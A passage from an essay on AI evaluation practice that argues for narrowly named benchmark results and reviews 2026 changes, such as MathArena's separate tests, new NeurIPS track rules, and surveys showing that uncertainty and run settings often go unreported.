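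The last objection is that narrow names make results less useful to people who, as Kearns notes, care about the ability and not the benchmark. A table with forty narrowly named rows would also be tiresome to read. But changing "final answers to contest problems" to "mathematical reasoning" adds no information about the system and hides the inference that the reader has to make. A table can group narrow scores under the heading "Mathematics", and anyone making a broader claim can argue for it in the text.

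### Did practice change in 2026?

MathArena, the clearest example of a benchmark that has changed, now has separate tests for final answers, formal proofs and responses to false claims. The last of these, BrokenArXiv, prompts models to try to prove statements that recent research has refuted. One such statement is that in some group of odd order, two randomly chosen elements have exactly a 1 in 17 chance of commuting (giving the same result in either order). Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to decide whether the model claims to have one. This makes it an easy way to test one part of what expert proof graders look for. In August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues also gave models Python and other mathematical software for the final-answer questions. They cited construct validity, since people use models with such tools in practice.

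MathArena still combines its tests into one headline figure, 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and presents the rise in that figure as progress in mathematical reasoning, but readers can look up the separate test scores.

Conference rules have changed too. NeurIPS (2026), one of the conferences in the review by Bean and colleagues, renamed its "Datasets & Benchmarks" track "Evaluations & Datasets". It asks authors who introduce a dataset to explain which claims the data can support, under what assumptions and with what limitations. It also tells reviewers to assess how rigorously a benchmark's makers designed its tasks and selected its items. These rules could matter more than a voluntary checklist because authors want their papers accepted, but the rules alone are not evidence that accepted benchmarks have improved.

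Some makers have begun to use the recommendations by Bean and colleagues to criticise earlier work. *CRAwLeR* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding legal documents, applies them to previous legal benchmarks and finds little explicit discussion of construct validity. It also criticises how their makers sampled items and defined the scope of what they measured.

Many papers still leave out basic information about uncertainty. Anand examined 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 that used AI judges to compare systems. Depending on how the papers were coded, between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, and fewer than a quarter reported whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. The share reporting uncertainty is much higher than the 16.0% in the earlier review, but the two studies covered different kinds of papers and addressed different questions, so the difference is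 not evidence of improvement.

Batzner and colleagues collected results for 2,273 benchmarks, stored in 31 different formats. On average across the formats, only 23% of the records included the temperature setting, and 30% included the sample size behind an uncertainty estimate. Missing details like these can make scores impossible to compare. For example, two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B are 63.7% and 48.8%, and the difference came from the testing software.

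Repeating the 445-benchmark review with the papers that NeurIPS accepted in September 2026 would better test whether practice has changed. The reviewers would first need a clearer rule for what counts as a definition.
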